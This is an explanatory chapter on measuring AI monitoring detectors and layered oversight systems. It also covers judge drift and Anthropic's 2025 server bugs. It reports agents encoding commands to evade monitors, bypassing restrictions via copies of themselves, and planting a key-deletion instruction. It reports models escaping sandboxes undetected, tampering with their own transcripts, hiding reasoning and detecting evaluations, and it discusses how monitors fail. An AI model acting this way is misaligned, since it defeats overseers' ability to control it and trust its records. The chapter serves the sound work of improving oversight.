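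Low precision is acceptable when missing a real problem is far worse than reviewing a false alert, or when the response is mild. If each alert only makes the assistant ask the user to confirm a deletion, the 10,000 false alerts add one needless question per thousand sessions. If each alert suspended an account instead, the same detector would lock out thousands of innocent customers a day. A team can also tolerate many false alerts if a second, more careful detector checks each alert before any person sees it.

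### Why recall is so hard to measure

Precision, the share of alerts that flag real failures, is fairly easy to measure. If a team reads 1,000 of the day's alerts, chosen at random, and finds about nine real failures, its estimate of precision is about 0.9%. Because of sampling error, anything from 0.4% to 1.7% would be a reasonable estimate. The work takes one person about a week.

To measure recall, the team also has to know how many failures the detector missed. If there are ten among the almost 10 million unflagged sessions, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of containing even one.

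Even if a random sample of unflagged sessions contains no missed failures, there may still be many in the rest. If a share p of the unflagged sessions are misses, the chance that n random sessions contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n cases with no failures, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. For a sample of 10,000 sessions, that is 3 in 10,000, or about 3,000 missed failures a day if there are 10 million unflagged sessions a day.

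The detector caught 90 real failures and may have missed anywhere from zero to 3,000, so its recall could be anywhere from 3% to 100%. To bring the upper limit down to ten misses a day, the team would have to read 3 million sessions without finding a missed failure.

When there are few enough conversations, people can read them all. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, did this for their own company's product, an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Software generated test conversations of five to nine user turns, a judge scored each one, and an automated gate decided whether it counted as a failure. Reviewers then read the full conversations and the tool calls. In one batch they found nine recurring problems, two of which the gate had caught. In a batch of 100 conversations they confirmed 23 defects, and the gate had flagged nothing. By the rule of three,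 the gate's recall on defects of that kind was at most about 13%.

In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 described a fault in the order confirmation or the shopping cart, but the judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of them under brand voice. The gate did not use these scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a hard-coded check. Recall has to be measured at the point where somebody would act, because measuring only the judge would have given a much better figure than the one that mattered to customers.

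Zhang and colleagues also found a pattern in the gaps. The judge did best on faults visible in one message, such as an invented statistic. It did badly on faults that show only when messages are read together, as when a customer mentioned a dairy allergy and then asked to confirm a cart with milk in it. The study covers one company's product and a few dozen defects, so its percentages probably don't apply widely. The pattern is more likely to hold elsewhere, at least for judges that score one turn at a time.

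### Looking for the missing failures

A team that can't read every session can focus on those where misses are likely. Suppose that eight of the ten misses are among the 50,000 sessions that scored just below the threshold. Reading 10,000 of those would turn up 1.6 misses on average, compared with 0.01 if the team picked 10,000 sessions without regard to score. Because the team read one in five sessions in this band, it can multiply the number of misses it found by five to estimate the band's total. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a similar routine at a service that explains its recommendations to users. People check about 300 explanations a week, sampled separately from those that the judge passed, sent for revision or dropped, with extra weight on new catalogue items.

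This works only for near misses. If the detector doesn't recognise a kind of failure, it will score those sessions as low as harmless ones. So the team still has to read some low-scoring sessions, where the rule of three applies in full.

Another approach is to rerun the detector on incidents the company already knows about. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a wide search for break-ins by Claude models found all four known cases again. That is reassuring, but a search that catches only 47% of break-ins would still find all four about one time in twenty. Known incidents are also a biased sample, because someone noticed them, and engineers have often tuned the detector on those cases.

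A team can plant cases to get enough failures to measure how many its monitoring system catches. It writes or generates transcripts that contain the failure, feeds them into the system and counts how many trigger alerts. If it plants 300 and 270 trigger alerts, the recall on planted cases is 90%, give or take about three and a half points. The team can also plant some in the reviewers' queue to estimate how many real failures tired reviewers dismiss.

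This recall is measured on planted cases, and real failures may be subtler, longer or of a kind that nobody thought to write. Recall can also depend heavily on how the cases are prepared. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the same monitor missed either under 1% or 23% of harmful actions, depending on how much effort had gone into preparing the attacks. A company that reports recall without describing its test cases therefore leaves out most of the information readers need to interpret it.

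### Estimating how common a failure is

Managers usually want to know how often the assistant fails, which is a different number from how often the detector flags it. The flag rate mixes real and false alerts:

flag rate = r × b + f × (1 − b)

Solving for the base rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests of any kind:

b = (flag rate − f) / (r − f)

This correction works well when the failure is common. The shop's detector flagged 41 of 160 German refund conversations, or 25.6%. The corrected rate is (0.256 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or 28.4%, which is about 45 conversations.

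It works terribly when the failure is rare. In the example with 10 million sessions, the flag rate is 0.1009%, and nearly all of it is false alarms. The correction subtracts one number from another that is almost identical, so a tiny error in either one is larger than the answer:

| False-alarm rate that the team believes | Estimated bad sessions a day |
|---|---|
| 0.09% | about 1,200 |
| 0.10% (the true value) | 100 |
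| 0.11% | about −1,000 |

An error of one hundredth of a percentage point changes an estimate of 100 failures to 1,200, or to a negative number. An error in recall has a much smaller effect. If the team believes recall is 80% when it is really 90%, the estimate rises from 100 to 113.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the uncertainty that shows why. Let p be the flag rate, n the number of sessions, m₀ the number of harmless sessions that people have labelled to measure f, and m₁ the number of labelled failures used to measure r. The variance of the estimate is then approximately

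[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − b)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + b² × r(1 − r)/m₁ ] / (r − f)²

The last term in the brackets is the uncertainty about recall, multiplied by b². With a base rate of 1 in 100,000, b² is one ten-billionth, so this term is negligible. The middle term is the uncertainty about the false-alarm rate, multiplied by (1 − b)², which is almost 1. If the team has labelled 10,000 harmless sessions, the standard error is about 3,500 bad sessions a day, while the true number is 100. To estimate that number to within 50 either way, the team would need about 190 million labelled sessions. Even this figure ignores the first term, the random daily variation that moves the number of false alerts up or down by about 100.

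Measuring common failures takes little labelling. In one case from Lee and colleagues, a judge with fairly high error rates passes 30% of answers, and about 200 labelled examples are enough to estimate the share of correct answers to within five percentage points.

For a rare failure, it is better to have people read the alerts, count the real ones and divide by recall. If 90 alerts a day are real and recall is 90%, there are 100 failures a day. This method needs no estimate of the false-alarm rate, but it depends fully on recall. If recall is really 45%, the same 90 alerts mean 200 failures a day. Both methods require finding out what the detector misses.

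The correction also fails when the detector barely separates good from bad. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the estimate becomes unstable as r − f approaches zero, because the formula divides by that difference. In the extreme case, the coffee agent's gate flagged none of the 100 conversations in the batch, including those with known defects, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero and cannot recover the true rate. According to the same paper, a team can reuse error rates measured on one model's output for another model only if the judge makes mistakes equally often on both. That is a strong assumption, since a new model may well fail in new ways.

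### When the judge's scores mean something else

So far the detector has had fixed, known error rates. Real judges and probes are less obliging.

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the failure is really there, so that about 80% of cases scored at 0.8 are real failures. Calibration depends on the base rate. Suppose engineers train a probe on equal numbers of good and bad examples, and it gives a session a score of 0.99. If the probe is calibrated on that mix, a score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 that a session from that mix is bad. In traffic where one session in 100,000 is bad, the same evidence gives odds of about 1 to 1,000, or a probability of 0.1%. An alert that prints "99% likely" would overstate the probability about a thousandfold.

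Researchers have found that judges can also be biased towards longer answers, answers in a particular position, and text written by a model like themselves. The main problem for monitoring is that such biases make error rates differ between slices of traffic. If long replies pass more easily, recall will be lowest in long agent sessions, and an average over all traffic will not show this.

Companies also replace their judges. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the common belief that newer judges are harsher. They had older and newer versions of three open-weight models score the same 348 research proposals, which had known defects, under identical instructions. The new Qwen was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. The new Gemma seemed slightly stricter, but the difference was uncertain. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals in the main pool the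 same score. It still wrote a specific rationale for each proposal and could still list defects, so someone who read only a few of its reviews would not have noticed the problem.

A shift of 0.3 standard deviations can greatly change the number of false alerts, because alerts come from the far end of the score distribution. If the scores of harmless sessions follow a bell curve and 0.1% of them score above the threshold, a judge that becomes stricter by that amount raises false alerts from 10,000 a day to about 26,000. A judge that becomes more lenient by the same amount cuts them to about 3,500 but also loses some real alerts. On a dashboard, either change would look like a change in the product.

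Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of damage. If all scores have moved by the same amount, the team can adjust the threshold. If the order of the cases has changed, the team has to score the old cases again, since no adjustment can restore the order. If the scores have collapsed onto one value, the team should not use the new judge. They also propose that teams run about 200 judge calls on known cases before any switch. These cases should be the team's own kind of material, because the Mistral judge that collapsed on proposals still worked on code reviews.

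Some judges change without notice when the company hosting them updates the underlying model. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to tell this apart from a real fall in quality. A team sets aside a fixed group of cases with human labels, called anchors, and has the current judge rescore one of them at regular intervals. Changes to the product can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels changes, the judge must have changed.

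Someone still has to decide how large a change in the gap should count. A common method is to run a statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate each time a new score arrives. But over hundreds of runs, such a test will usually raise at least one false alarm, and in Li's trials it did so on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. Li instead keeps a running number that starts at 1. After each anchor, the monitor multiplies it by 1 + λ(g₀ − g), where g₀ is the usual gap, g is the new one and λ is a weight chosen from earlier results only. (A second running number, with the sign reversed, detects a change in the other direction.) While the judge stays the same, the factor averages 1, so the number has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. An engineer can check it as often as they like without adding false alarms.

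If the anchors raise an alarm before the quality monitor does, or within a set window afterwards, Li's method attributes the alarm to a change in the judge. It detected a silent version change in all 60 runs. When a stricter judge prompt also affected the quality scores, it correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

Anchors are useful because they stay fixed, but for the same reason they miss some drift. *PromptOps* (2026) shows that an unchanged judge can stop agreeing with people because users start asking for different things or the company changes a policy. The anchors are old cases, so the judge will still score them as before. Only fresh human labels reveal this drift, which is a good reason for a weekly sample like the one at the recommendation service.

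### When the human reviewers disagree

All these methods treat human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues state that their formulas assume people agree or have some procedure for settling disputes. The recommendation service has several people label the same explanations, which gives it a consensus and a measure of how far the labellers differ. The judge then has to differ from the labellers no more than they differ from one another. Demanding closer agreement would make little sense, because a judge that agreed with one labeller more closely than the other labellers did would mostly be copying that person's habits.

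Reviewers' mistakes distort the estimate of missed failures most when failures are rare. If the reviewers of those 10,000 unflagged sessions mislabel one harmless session in a thousand as bad, they will report about ten missed failures where the expected number is 0.01. Scaled to the full traffic, that would imply 10,000 missed failures a day, all of them actually harmless sessions. Every supposed miss therefore needs a second check. In the largest batch from the coffee agent, reviewers first identified 147 suspected problems, and only 85 survived a second check meant to refute them.

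### What developers disclose

The public has very little information about how often alerts are right in what is arguably the most important monitoring, that of AI companies' own internal agents. The companies use these agents for work that includes safety research, and have other models read the transcripts afterwards for signs of sabotage. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 fellowship report from an AI governance research organisation, examines what the companies publish about this monitoring. It identifies only two that have published anything, Anthropic and OpenAI, and concludes that outsiders can't judge from those disclosures how well the monitoring works.

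Both companies test their monitors with planted cases. Anthropic reports how often its monitor flags them, but later filters can discard flagged transcripts, and the company doesn't report how many planted cases reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything its employees have flagged independently. This is a weak test if employees notice only the obvious cases.

GovAI asks companies to report what share of model output they monitor in each type of deployment, and how much time passes between an attack and its detection. It also asks them to report what share of planted cases reach a human reviewer and what share of those the reviewer escalates. GovAI asks that the planted cases resemble real attacks, since otherwise these last two shares mean little.

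One of these numbers is not enough on its own. Suppose a company monitors 80% of its agents' output, the monitor flags 90% of the bad transcripts in it, later filters keep 70% of those, and reviewers escalate 80% of what they see. Only about 40% of attacks (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8) would lead to a response, yet the company could truthfully publish "our monitor detects 90% of attacks". The delay belongs on the list because this monitoring happens after the fact. An agent can do a lot of damage in an afternoon, and an alert the next morning can only help repair it.

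### Visible reasoning is becoming weaker evidence

Many of these monitors read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, as well as its actions. This reasoning has been valuable evidence because it can show what the agent intends, such as a plan to skip the tests. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to the reasoning did better than monitors that saw only actions, and that leading models could generally, though not perfectly, be monitored this way.

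The advantage seems to be shrinking. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports tests that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on leading models before their release. Many of the properties that monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

One of these properties is that hard problems force a model to write out its steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a given topic out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only under explicit instructions and gives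 no figure for how often it happens in ordinary use.

In another test, AISI told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alert, against less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, which the 45% figure excludes, so it escaped without an alert in about 16% of all runs. It was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught almost all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Even so, the result weakens the hope that monitoring actions can make up for less informative reasoning.

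OpenAI also reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra had become markedly harder to monitor, and Google DeepMind acknowledged a decline for its Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines the causes. Better pretraining and some changes in architecture improve a model's ability to reason without writing the steps down, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase its control over what it writes. The study describes both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

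A quoted passage in which the agent states its intention to break a rule is still about as good evidence as it ever was. Reasoning that shows no such intention is now less reassuring, so the loss is mainly in recall, which was already the hardest quantity to measure. Recall figures also go out of date quickly, because planted cases built from an older model's transcripts may be full of written confessions that a newer model would leave out. Watching whether the new model misbehaves in a test isn't enough either, because it may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. 凤凰网 reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of the runs in one pre-release test.

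## Combining cheap screening with deeper investigation

In the example with 10 million sessions a day, the detector gave people 10,090 alerts to review, of which 90 were real. A careful judge could sort them better, and though running it on all 10 million sessions would take far too much compute, running it on only the alerts is practical. Layered monitoring therefore uses a detector that needs little compute to check every session. Each later layer checks only what the previous one passed on, with more time and usually more evidence for each case.

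### What a second stage does to the numbers

Suppose the second stage is a judge that keeps 95% of the real alerts and 1% of the false ones.

| | Real alerts | False alerts | Precision | Overall recall | Reading time at 3 minutes per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 90% | about 500 hours |
| After the second stage | about 86 | 100 | 46% | about 86% | about 9 hours |

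People now open 186 cases a day instead of 10,090, and nearly half of the 186 are real failures. The first flag raised the odds of a real failure to about 1 to 111. The second stage multiplies those odds by 95 (95% divided by 1%), which brings them close to even.

The second stage dismisses four or five real failures a day that the first stage had caught, but it saves about 495 hours of reading, or 110 hours for each failure missed. Most companies would probably accept that tradeoff. Raising the first detector's threshold worked less well. The high threshold in the earlier table still left 500 false alerts and cut recall to 60%, because it only required more of the same evidence, whereas a second stage can use different evidence.

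Screening first also reduces the computing bill. If the judge costs 5 cents per session (an invented price), running it on every session costs $500,000 a day, while running it only on the alerts costs about $500.

The team has to measure the judge's false-positive rate on alerts from the first stage, though. The harmless sessions that reach the judge are ones the first stage wrongly flagged, so they are harder to classify than average. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary sessions may wrongly flag a much larger share of these.

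Once the queue is short enough for people to read, a further layer is more useful if it gathers evidence about each case than if it discards cases. Suppose a third filter kept 95% of the real alerts and 10% of the false ones. People would see about 81 real cases and 10 false ones, a precision of 89%, but the filter would discard four more real failures to save less than five hours of reading, or roughly one hour per missed failure. If the failure is the deletion of someone's files, catching it is well worth an hour of reading.

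### Errors that the layers share

The arithmetic above assumed that the judge keeps only 1% of the false alerts, whatever caused them. Suppose instead that in 1,000 of the 10,000 false alerts, the user approved the deletion by clicking a button, and the transcript doesn't record clicks. The detector flags these sessions because the transcript shows a deletion and no permission. The judge uses the same transcript and makes the same mistake, keeping perhaps 90% of them. With 1% of the other 9,000, that leaves 990 false alerts instead of 100. Precision falls from 46% to 8%, and the reviewers' queue grows almost sixfold. A more intelligent judge would not help much, because the user's approval isn't in the transcript. A simple program with access to the log of clicks would clear most of these cases.

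Shared misses work differently. A real failure reaches a person only if every layer flags it, so if the first layer misses it, it makes no difference whether the judge would have caught it. Overall recall can therefore never exceed the first layer's, however good the later layers are. Shared misses do harm when a team uses one layer to check another, because the judge misses the same failures as the detector and makes it look as if the detector missed nothing.

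Layers can share mistakes because they read the same record or are built on similar models. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, note that developers often build their monitors from their own internal models. Such a monitor may accept the same bad excuse that convinced the agent. In a worse case, a scheming model might decline to report a copy of itself.

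The record can also be faulty. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goodfire, models involved in that incident tried to tamper with their own transcripts to hide what they had done. An agent that can edit its transcript can mislead every layer that reads only the transcript. Network logs or a payment provider's records are then better evidence, provided the agent can't access them.

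### OpenAI's single reviewer of March 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI monitored its own coding agents using GPT-5.4 Thinking at its highest reasoning effort. The model reviewed each agent's full context, including tool calls and written reasoning, and covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The remaining traffic came mainly from unusual or local setups. People received the more severe cases within 30 minutes.

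The reviewer found agents that encoded commands so that monitors could not easily read them, called other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI concluded that its models could be too eager to work around restrictions in pursuit of a user's goal, but it had not found sabotage or scheming.

In one case, an automated loop kept asking an agent for the time. After hundreds of requests, the agent began to answer with text that read like instructions from a user, including a command to delete the folder that holds a computer's login keys. OpenAI thought the agent was extremely confused, while some readers thought it was trying to make the loop stop. The obvious repair is to fix the loop. "Attempted prompt injection" (planting instructions in text that another model will read) is an accurate label for the behaviour, but it doesn't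 explain why the agent did it.

OpenAI drew an objection for using GPT-5.4, its latest model, to review agents that ran on similar models. Its team agreed that collusion was a risk to measure, but argued that its strongest models were still the best choice for the time being, partly because the misbehaviour it saw came mostly from a fixation on finishing the task, or on seeming to. An agent with that fixation has no obvious reason to protect another agent. The team also checked each run with several monitors, including older models, which should reduce shared errors.

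The 99.9% coverage figure was for coding traffic, but OpenAI also ran models in training and in evaluations. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks of outside testing that found gaps in the system's coverage as it stood in July. monika_j and Hobbhahn treat coverage and detection as separate claims that each need a test. This distinction is useful because even a perfect reviewer can't detect problems in runs it never receives.

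### The layers of October 2026

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes a system with four automated layers, numbered 0 to 3, followed by a human response. The system now covers every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The case of the agent and the loop dates from March, but it is useful for illustrating how a diagnosis could develop from layer to layer.

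**Layer 0** consists of activation probes, which score every token the model produces and pass the activity to the next layer when a score is concerning. In the loop case, a probe might react to the command to delete the keys. Its score would show which concept the probe had detected and roughly where, but not whether the agent had run the command, quoted it or warned against it.

A screening layer like this can easily miss a failure made up of many harmless parts. In one of the ChatGPT conversations that Sheahan studied, the assistant ended eight turns in a row with the same offer of further help instead of taking the obvious next step. None of the offers was a problem on its own, so a probe that scores tokens would be unlikely to flag any of them.

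OpenAI therefore also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that was not flagged. In the example with 10 million sessions, this would add about 500,000 sessions a day, around fifty times the number of alerts. On average, they would include one missed failure every two days. If the reviewer wrongly flagged one in a thousand of these sessions, it would add 500 false alerts a day, or about 1,000 for each missed failure in the sample.

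Reviewing this sample is one of the few ways to learn what the probes miss, even though it seems wasteful. Over 30 days, about 15 of the 300 missed failures would fall into the sample, and a reviewer with 95% recall would find about 14 of them. Dividing 14 by the 5% sampling rate and the reviewer's 95% recall gives an estimate of 295 misses, close to the actual 300. The team could then correctly estimate the probes' recall at about 90%.

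The estimate assumes that the reviewer doesn't tend to miss the same cases as the probes. If the probes' misses were also hard for the reviewer, and it found only three of the 15, the same calculation would give 63 misses and a recall of 98%. The team would then believe its probes were nearly perfect because the reviewer had missed the same cases.

Random selection is also good at finding failures that recur. If the system selects whole runs independently, a behaviour that the probes never detect has a 95% chance of reaching the reviewer at least once after it occurs in 59 runs. Goodfire counts hundreds of agents in the Hugging Face incident, so the sample would almost certainly have included some of their runs. A single agent that does something terrible once would still have a 95% chance of being left out of the sample.

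**Layer 1: a model-based reviewer.** The reviewer is a judge that mainly names the behaviour and rates its urgency. For the loop, it could report that the agent wrote text in the form of a user's instruction to delete login keys, and quote the line, which is enough for an engineer to understand the alert. Only activity that the reviewer flags goes on to the next layer, which excludes most of the random 5%.

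The urgency rating matters as much as the verdict. If the reviewer correctly describes a break-in but marks it low priority, people may not open the case until the agent has finished.

**Layer 2 is an investigative agent.** A judge normally just reads what it receives and answers, but an agent can take several steps, so it can form a possible explanation and look for evidence against it. With the loop, it could go back through the hundreds of earlier requests and find where the replies changed. If the monitored agent answered the first few hundred normally and then became erratic, the repetition is a likely trigger. If it had planted similar instructions in its first reply, the explanation would have to be something else. The investigative agent can therefore give a first account of how the behaviour came about. It can also drop cases that have an innocent explanation, and the remaining cases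 go to the next layer.

**Layer 3: automated investigation against other records.** The system compares the case with information from outside the run. To assess the harm, it could check records of executed commands to see whether any program carried out the instruction to delete the keys. It could also check whether the same thing happened in other runs, to find out how much of the service is affected.

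Outside records can also reveal errors that layers share when they read the same text. Sheahan gives the example of a user who had felt a strong earthquake and asked ChatGPT where its epicentre was. The assistant named a different, weaker earthquake somewhere else, and stood by its answer when the user objected. A judge inferred from the user's objections that the assistant's sources were out of date. If the user hadn't objected, the judge would have had much less evidence, but a single query to a public list of earthquakes would still have exposed the error.

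By this stage, a human responder should have a named behaviour, the evidence for it, a probable explanation and some idea of its scope. They still have to decide whether the explanation is right and whether to stop the agent. In the loop case, they could stop the loop without determining the agent's intent. Deciding whether to change the model's training is harder, because they would need to know whether the agent was confused or acting more deliberately.

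*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in August for its riskiest work adds about a fifth to the computing cost of that work. The company has said it won't pass this cost on to customers. Deep review of everything would presumably cost far more. The random sample sets a minimum cost for a layered system. If reviewing a run takes as much computing as producing it, a 5% sample adds 5% to the computing bill before anyone investigates an alert.

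### How the new system did in tests

OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat the monitors. The system flagged 79.6% of recorded incident cases as urgent and about 90% at any priority. The lower-priority flags might not have gotten a quick response, so for an agent that works at machine speed, 79.6% is probably the better guide to how many incidents people could interrupt.

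The share of cases flagged as urgent varied widely with the choice of reviewer, from 20.4% with one model to 63.4% and 79.6% with two others. Prompt tuning may explain some of this gap, since instructions refined for one model can put another at a disadvantage, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. In Sheahan's tests, too, using a stronger model improved a judge's severity ratings more than letting it think for longer did.

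These figures complicate the advice to mix different models to avoid shared errors. Suppose OpenAI added the weakest of the three reviewers as a second opinion and treated a case as urgent if either model flagged it. If their misses were unrelated, the share flagged as urgent would rise from 79.6% to about 84%. If the weak reviewer found only cases that the strong one also found, it would add only false alarms. Adding a weak model is worthwhile only if it flags urgent cases that the strong model misses, and a team can find that out only by comparing the individual cases each one missed.

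The percentages measure only the reviewer's verdicts, and in daily use the reviewer sees most cases only if the probes forward them. If the probes forwarded 90% of such incidents and the reviewer's performance stayed the same, the two layers together would flag about 72% as urgent.

OpenAI also replayed the Hugging Face incident through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models escaped from their sandbox. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the original incident happened during cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's technical report on the incident adds that the company's production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. If so, the problem in July was largely that OpenAI had suitable detectors but was not using them in those evaluations.

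Half an hour is fast compared with the weeks that some faults in the first section went unexplained, but whether it is fast enough depends on what the agents can do in that time. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, so nearly all of the delay would come before that decision. According to the technical report, agents used an internal software store to communicate in unexpected ways in May and compromised it in early July, before the escape. An alert about either event would have been more useful than a faster alert about the escape.

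The replay is still encouraging, but it covers a single incident, which OpenAI's engineers had studied closely while strengthening the system. The reviewer's results across many recorded cases are a better guide to how it would handle a new kind of incident.

### What Anthropic and Google have disclosed

Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents also has several stages. Its published results on planted cases cover only the first stage, so they don't show how many real failures the later stages discard.

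Google DeepMind has published useful technical work on the first layer. Kramár and colleagues found that pairing their probes with a language model gave high accuracy with little compute, since the language model examined only some of the traffic. But those probes are designed to detect misuse by users. GovAI found no published account of how Google monitors its internal agents, so outsiders can't compare its system with the other two.

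## Detecting that a behaviour has become more common

OpenAI's layers check one run at a time for evidence of failure, but some failures can't be detected from a single run. A coding assistant that is working normally sometimes writes a bad line of code, so one bad line doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. If the share of sessions with bad code rises from 4% to 6%, something has probably changed, but you can only see the rise by counting across many sessions. Small changes in a rate are hard to tell from chance, which is a large part of why Anthropic took weeks to explain the complaints of August 2025.

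### Anthropic's three server bugs

Those complaints came from three bugs that overlapped in time. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and offers it through its own services, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Each bug affected a different part of this system:

| Bug | Active on Anthropic's own service | Models | Symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
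| Requests sent to servers meant for very long inputs | August 5 to September 4 | Sonnet 4 | Generally worse answers |
| Misconfigured TPU servers | August 25 to September 2 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code |
| Compiler bug in the choice of the next token | Late August to mid-September | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Most probable token sometimes missing |

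The rates differed as much as the symptoms. Misrouting reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, but Anthropic found that it peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. A Bedrock customer could reasonably have thought that people complaining online were imagining things. Meanwhile, about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to a wrong server. A fault that is rare among requests can easily reach many users. At a rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 45 messages has about a 30% chance of at least one hit, if the hits are independent. (They weren't, because of the sticky routing.)

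The compiler bug was the hardest to reproduce. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks among likely tokens, was zero, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they took to be the root cause, a mismatch in numerical precision, and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding a second bug, in a fast but approximate routine for finding the most probable tokens. This routine sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (how many requests a server processes together). Its behaviour also changed when engineers switched on debugging tools, and the same prompt could fail once and work the next time.

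Anthropic published its diagnosis in stages. Willison (2025) quotes an early notice in which the company attributed 56.5 hours of worse answers from Opus 4.1 to a rollout of server software and said that Opus 4 had the same problem. On September 9, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page of dated status updates, listed two more bugs, in Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5. The company added Opus 3 to the list on September 12 and published the full postmortem on September 17.

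Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks did not detect the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If an agent writes a broken line of code, sees the test fail and repairs the line, an evaluation that scores only the finished program records a pass. Anthropic also concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce bugs, especially conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

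Afterwards, Anthropic developed evaluations that more reliably separate working implementations from broken ones, and added a deployment test for unexpected characters. It replaced the approximate routine with an exact one, which was slightly less efficient. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and to build tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy.

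### How many trials a comparison needs

How noisy an evaluation is depends mostly on how many trials it contains. To find the number needed to compare two pass rates, p₁ and p₂, the online calculator published by Zarathu uses a standard formula, which for groups of equal size is:

n = [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] × ((z_α + z_β) / (p₁ − p₂))²

Here n is the number of trials in each group, and the term in square brackets is the random variation of single pass-or-fail trials. Setting z_α to 1.96 gives the test a 5% false-alarm rate, and setting z_β to 0.84 gives it an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it is real (its power). With these values, (z_α + z_β)² is about 7.85.

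For a drop from 80% to 77%, the sum in brackets is 0.16 + 0.177, or 0.337. Dividing by 0.03² and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 2,900 trials per group. A daily evaluation of 50 tasks would be very unlikely to detect such a drop.

Now suppose that a fault like the misrouting lowers the pass rate from 80% to 50% on the servers it affects. (These pass rates are invented. The shares of traffic are Anthropic's.)

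| What the team measures | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Trials per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic, 0.8% of it affected | 80% | 79.76% | about 440,000 |
| All traffic, 16% of it affected | 80% | 75.2% | about 1,200 |
| The affected servers alone | 80% | 50% | about 36 |

The number of trials needed grows with the inverse square of the difference to be detected. Spreading the fault over all traffic makes the difference 125 times smaller, so the team needs more than ten thousand times as many trials. The table also suggests why the reports became much harder to ignore at the end of August, when the affected share rose towards 16%.

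The figure of 36 trials applies only if the team already separates traffic by server pool. If the team draws requests at random, it needs about 4,500 to get 36 from the affected pool, which is still only about 1% of 440,000. The formula also slightly underestimates the number needed for groups this small, so a careful team might take 50.

Slicing therefore gives a test more statistical power and provides much of the diagnosis. If the pass rate is 50% in one server pool and 80% elsewhere, engineers know which machines to inspect. An overall fall from 80% to 79.76% gives them almost no idea where to look, even if they have enough trials to be sure it's real. But the team has to record the server pool, chip type, software version and model with every request, because it usually can't reconstruct them later. These labels also help protect privacy, because an automated judge can score a conversation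 and add its verdict to the server pool's count without an engineer reading the conversation.

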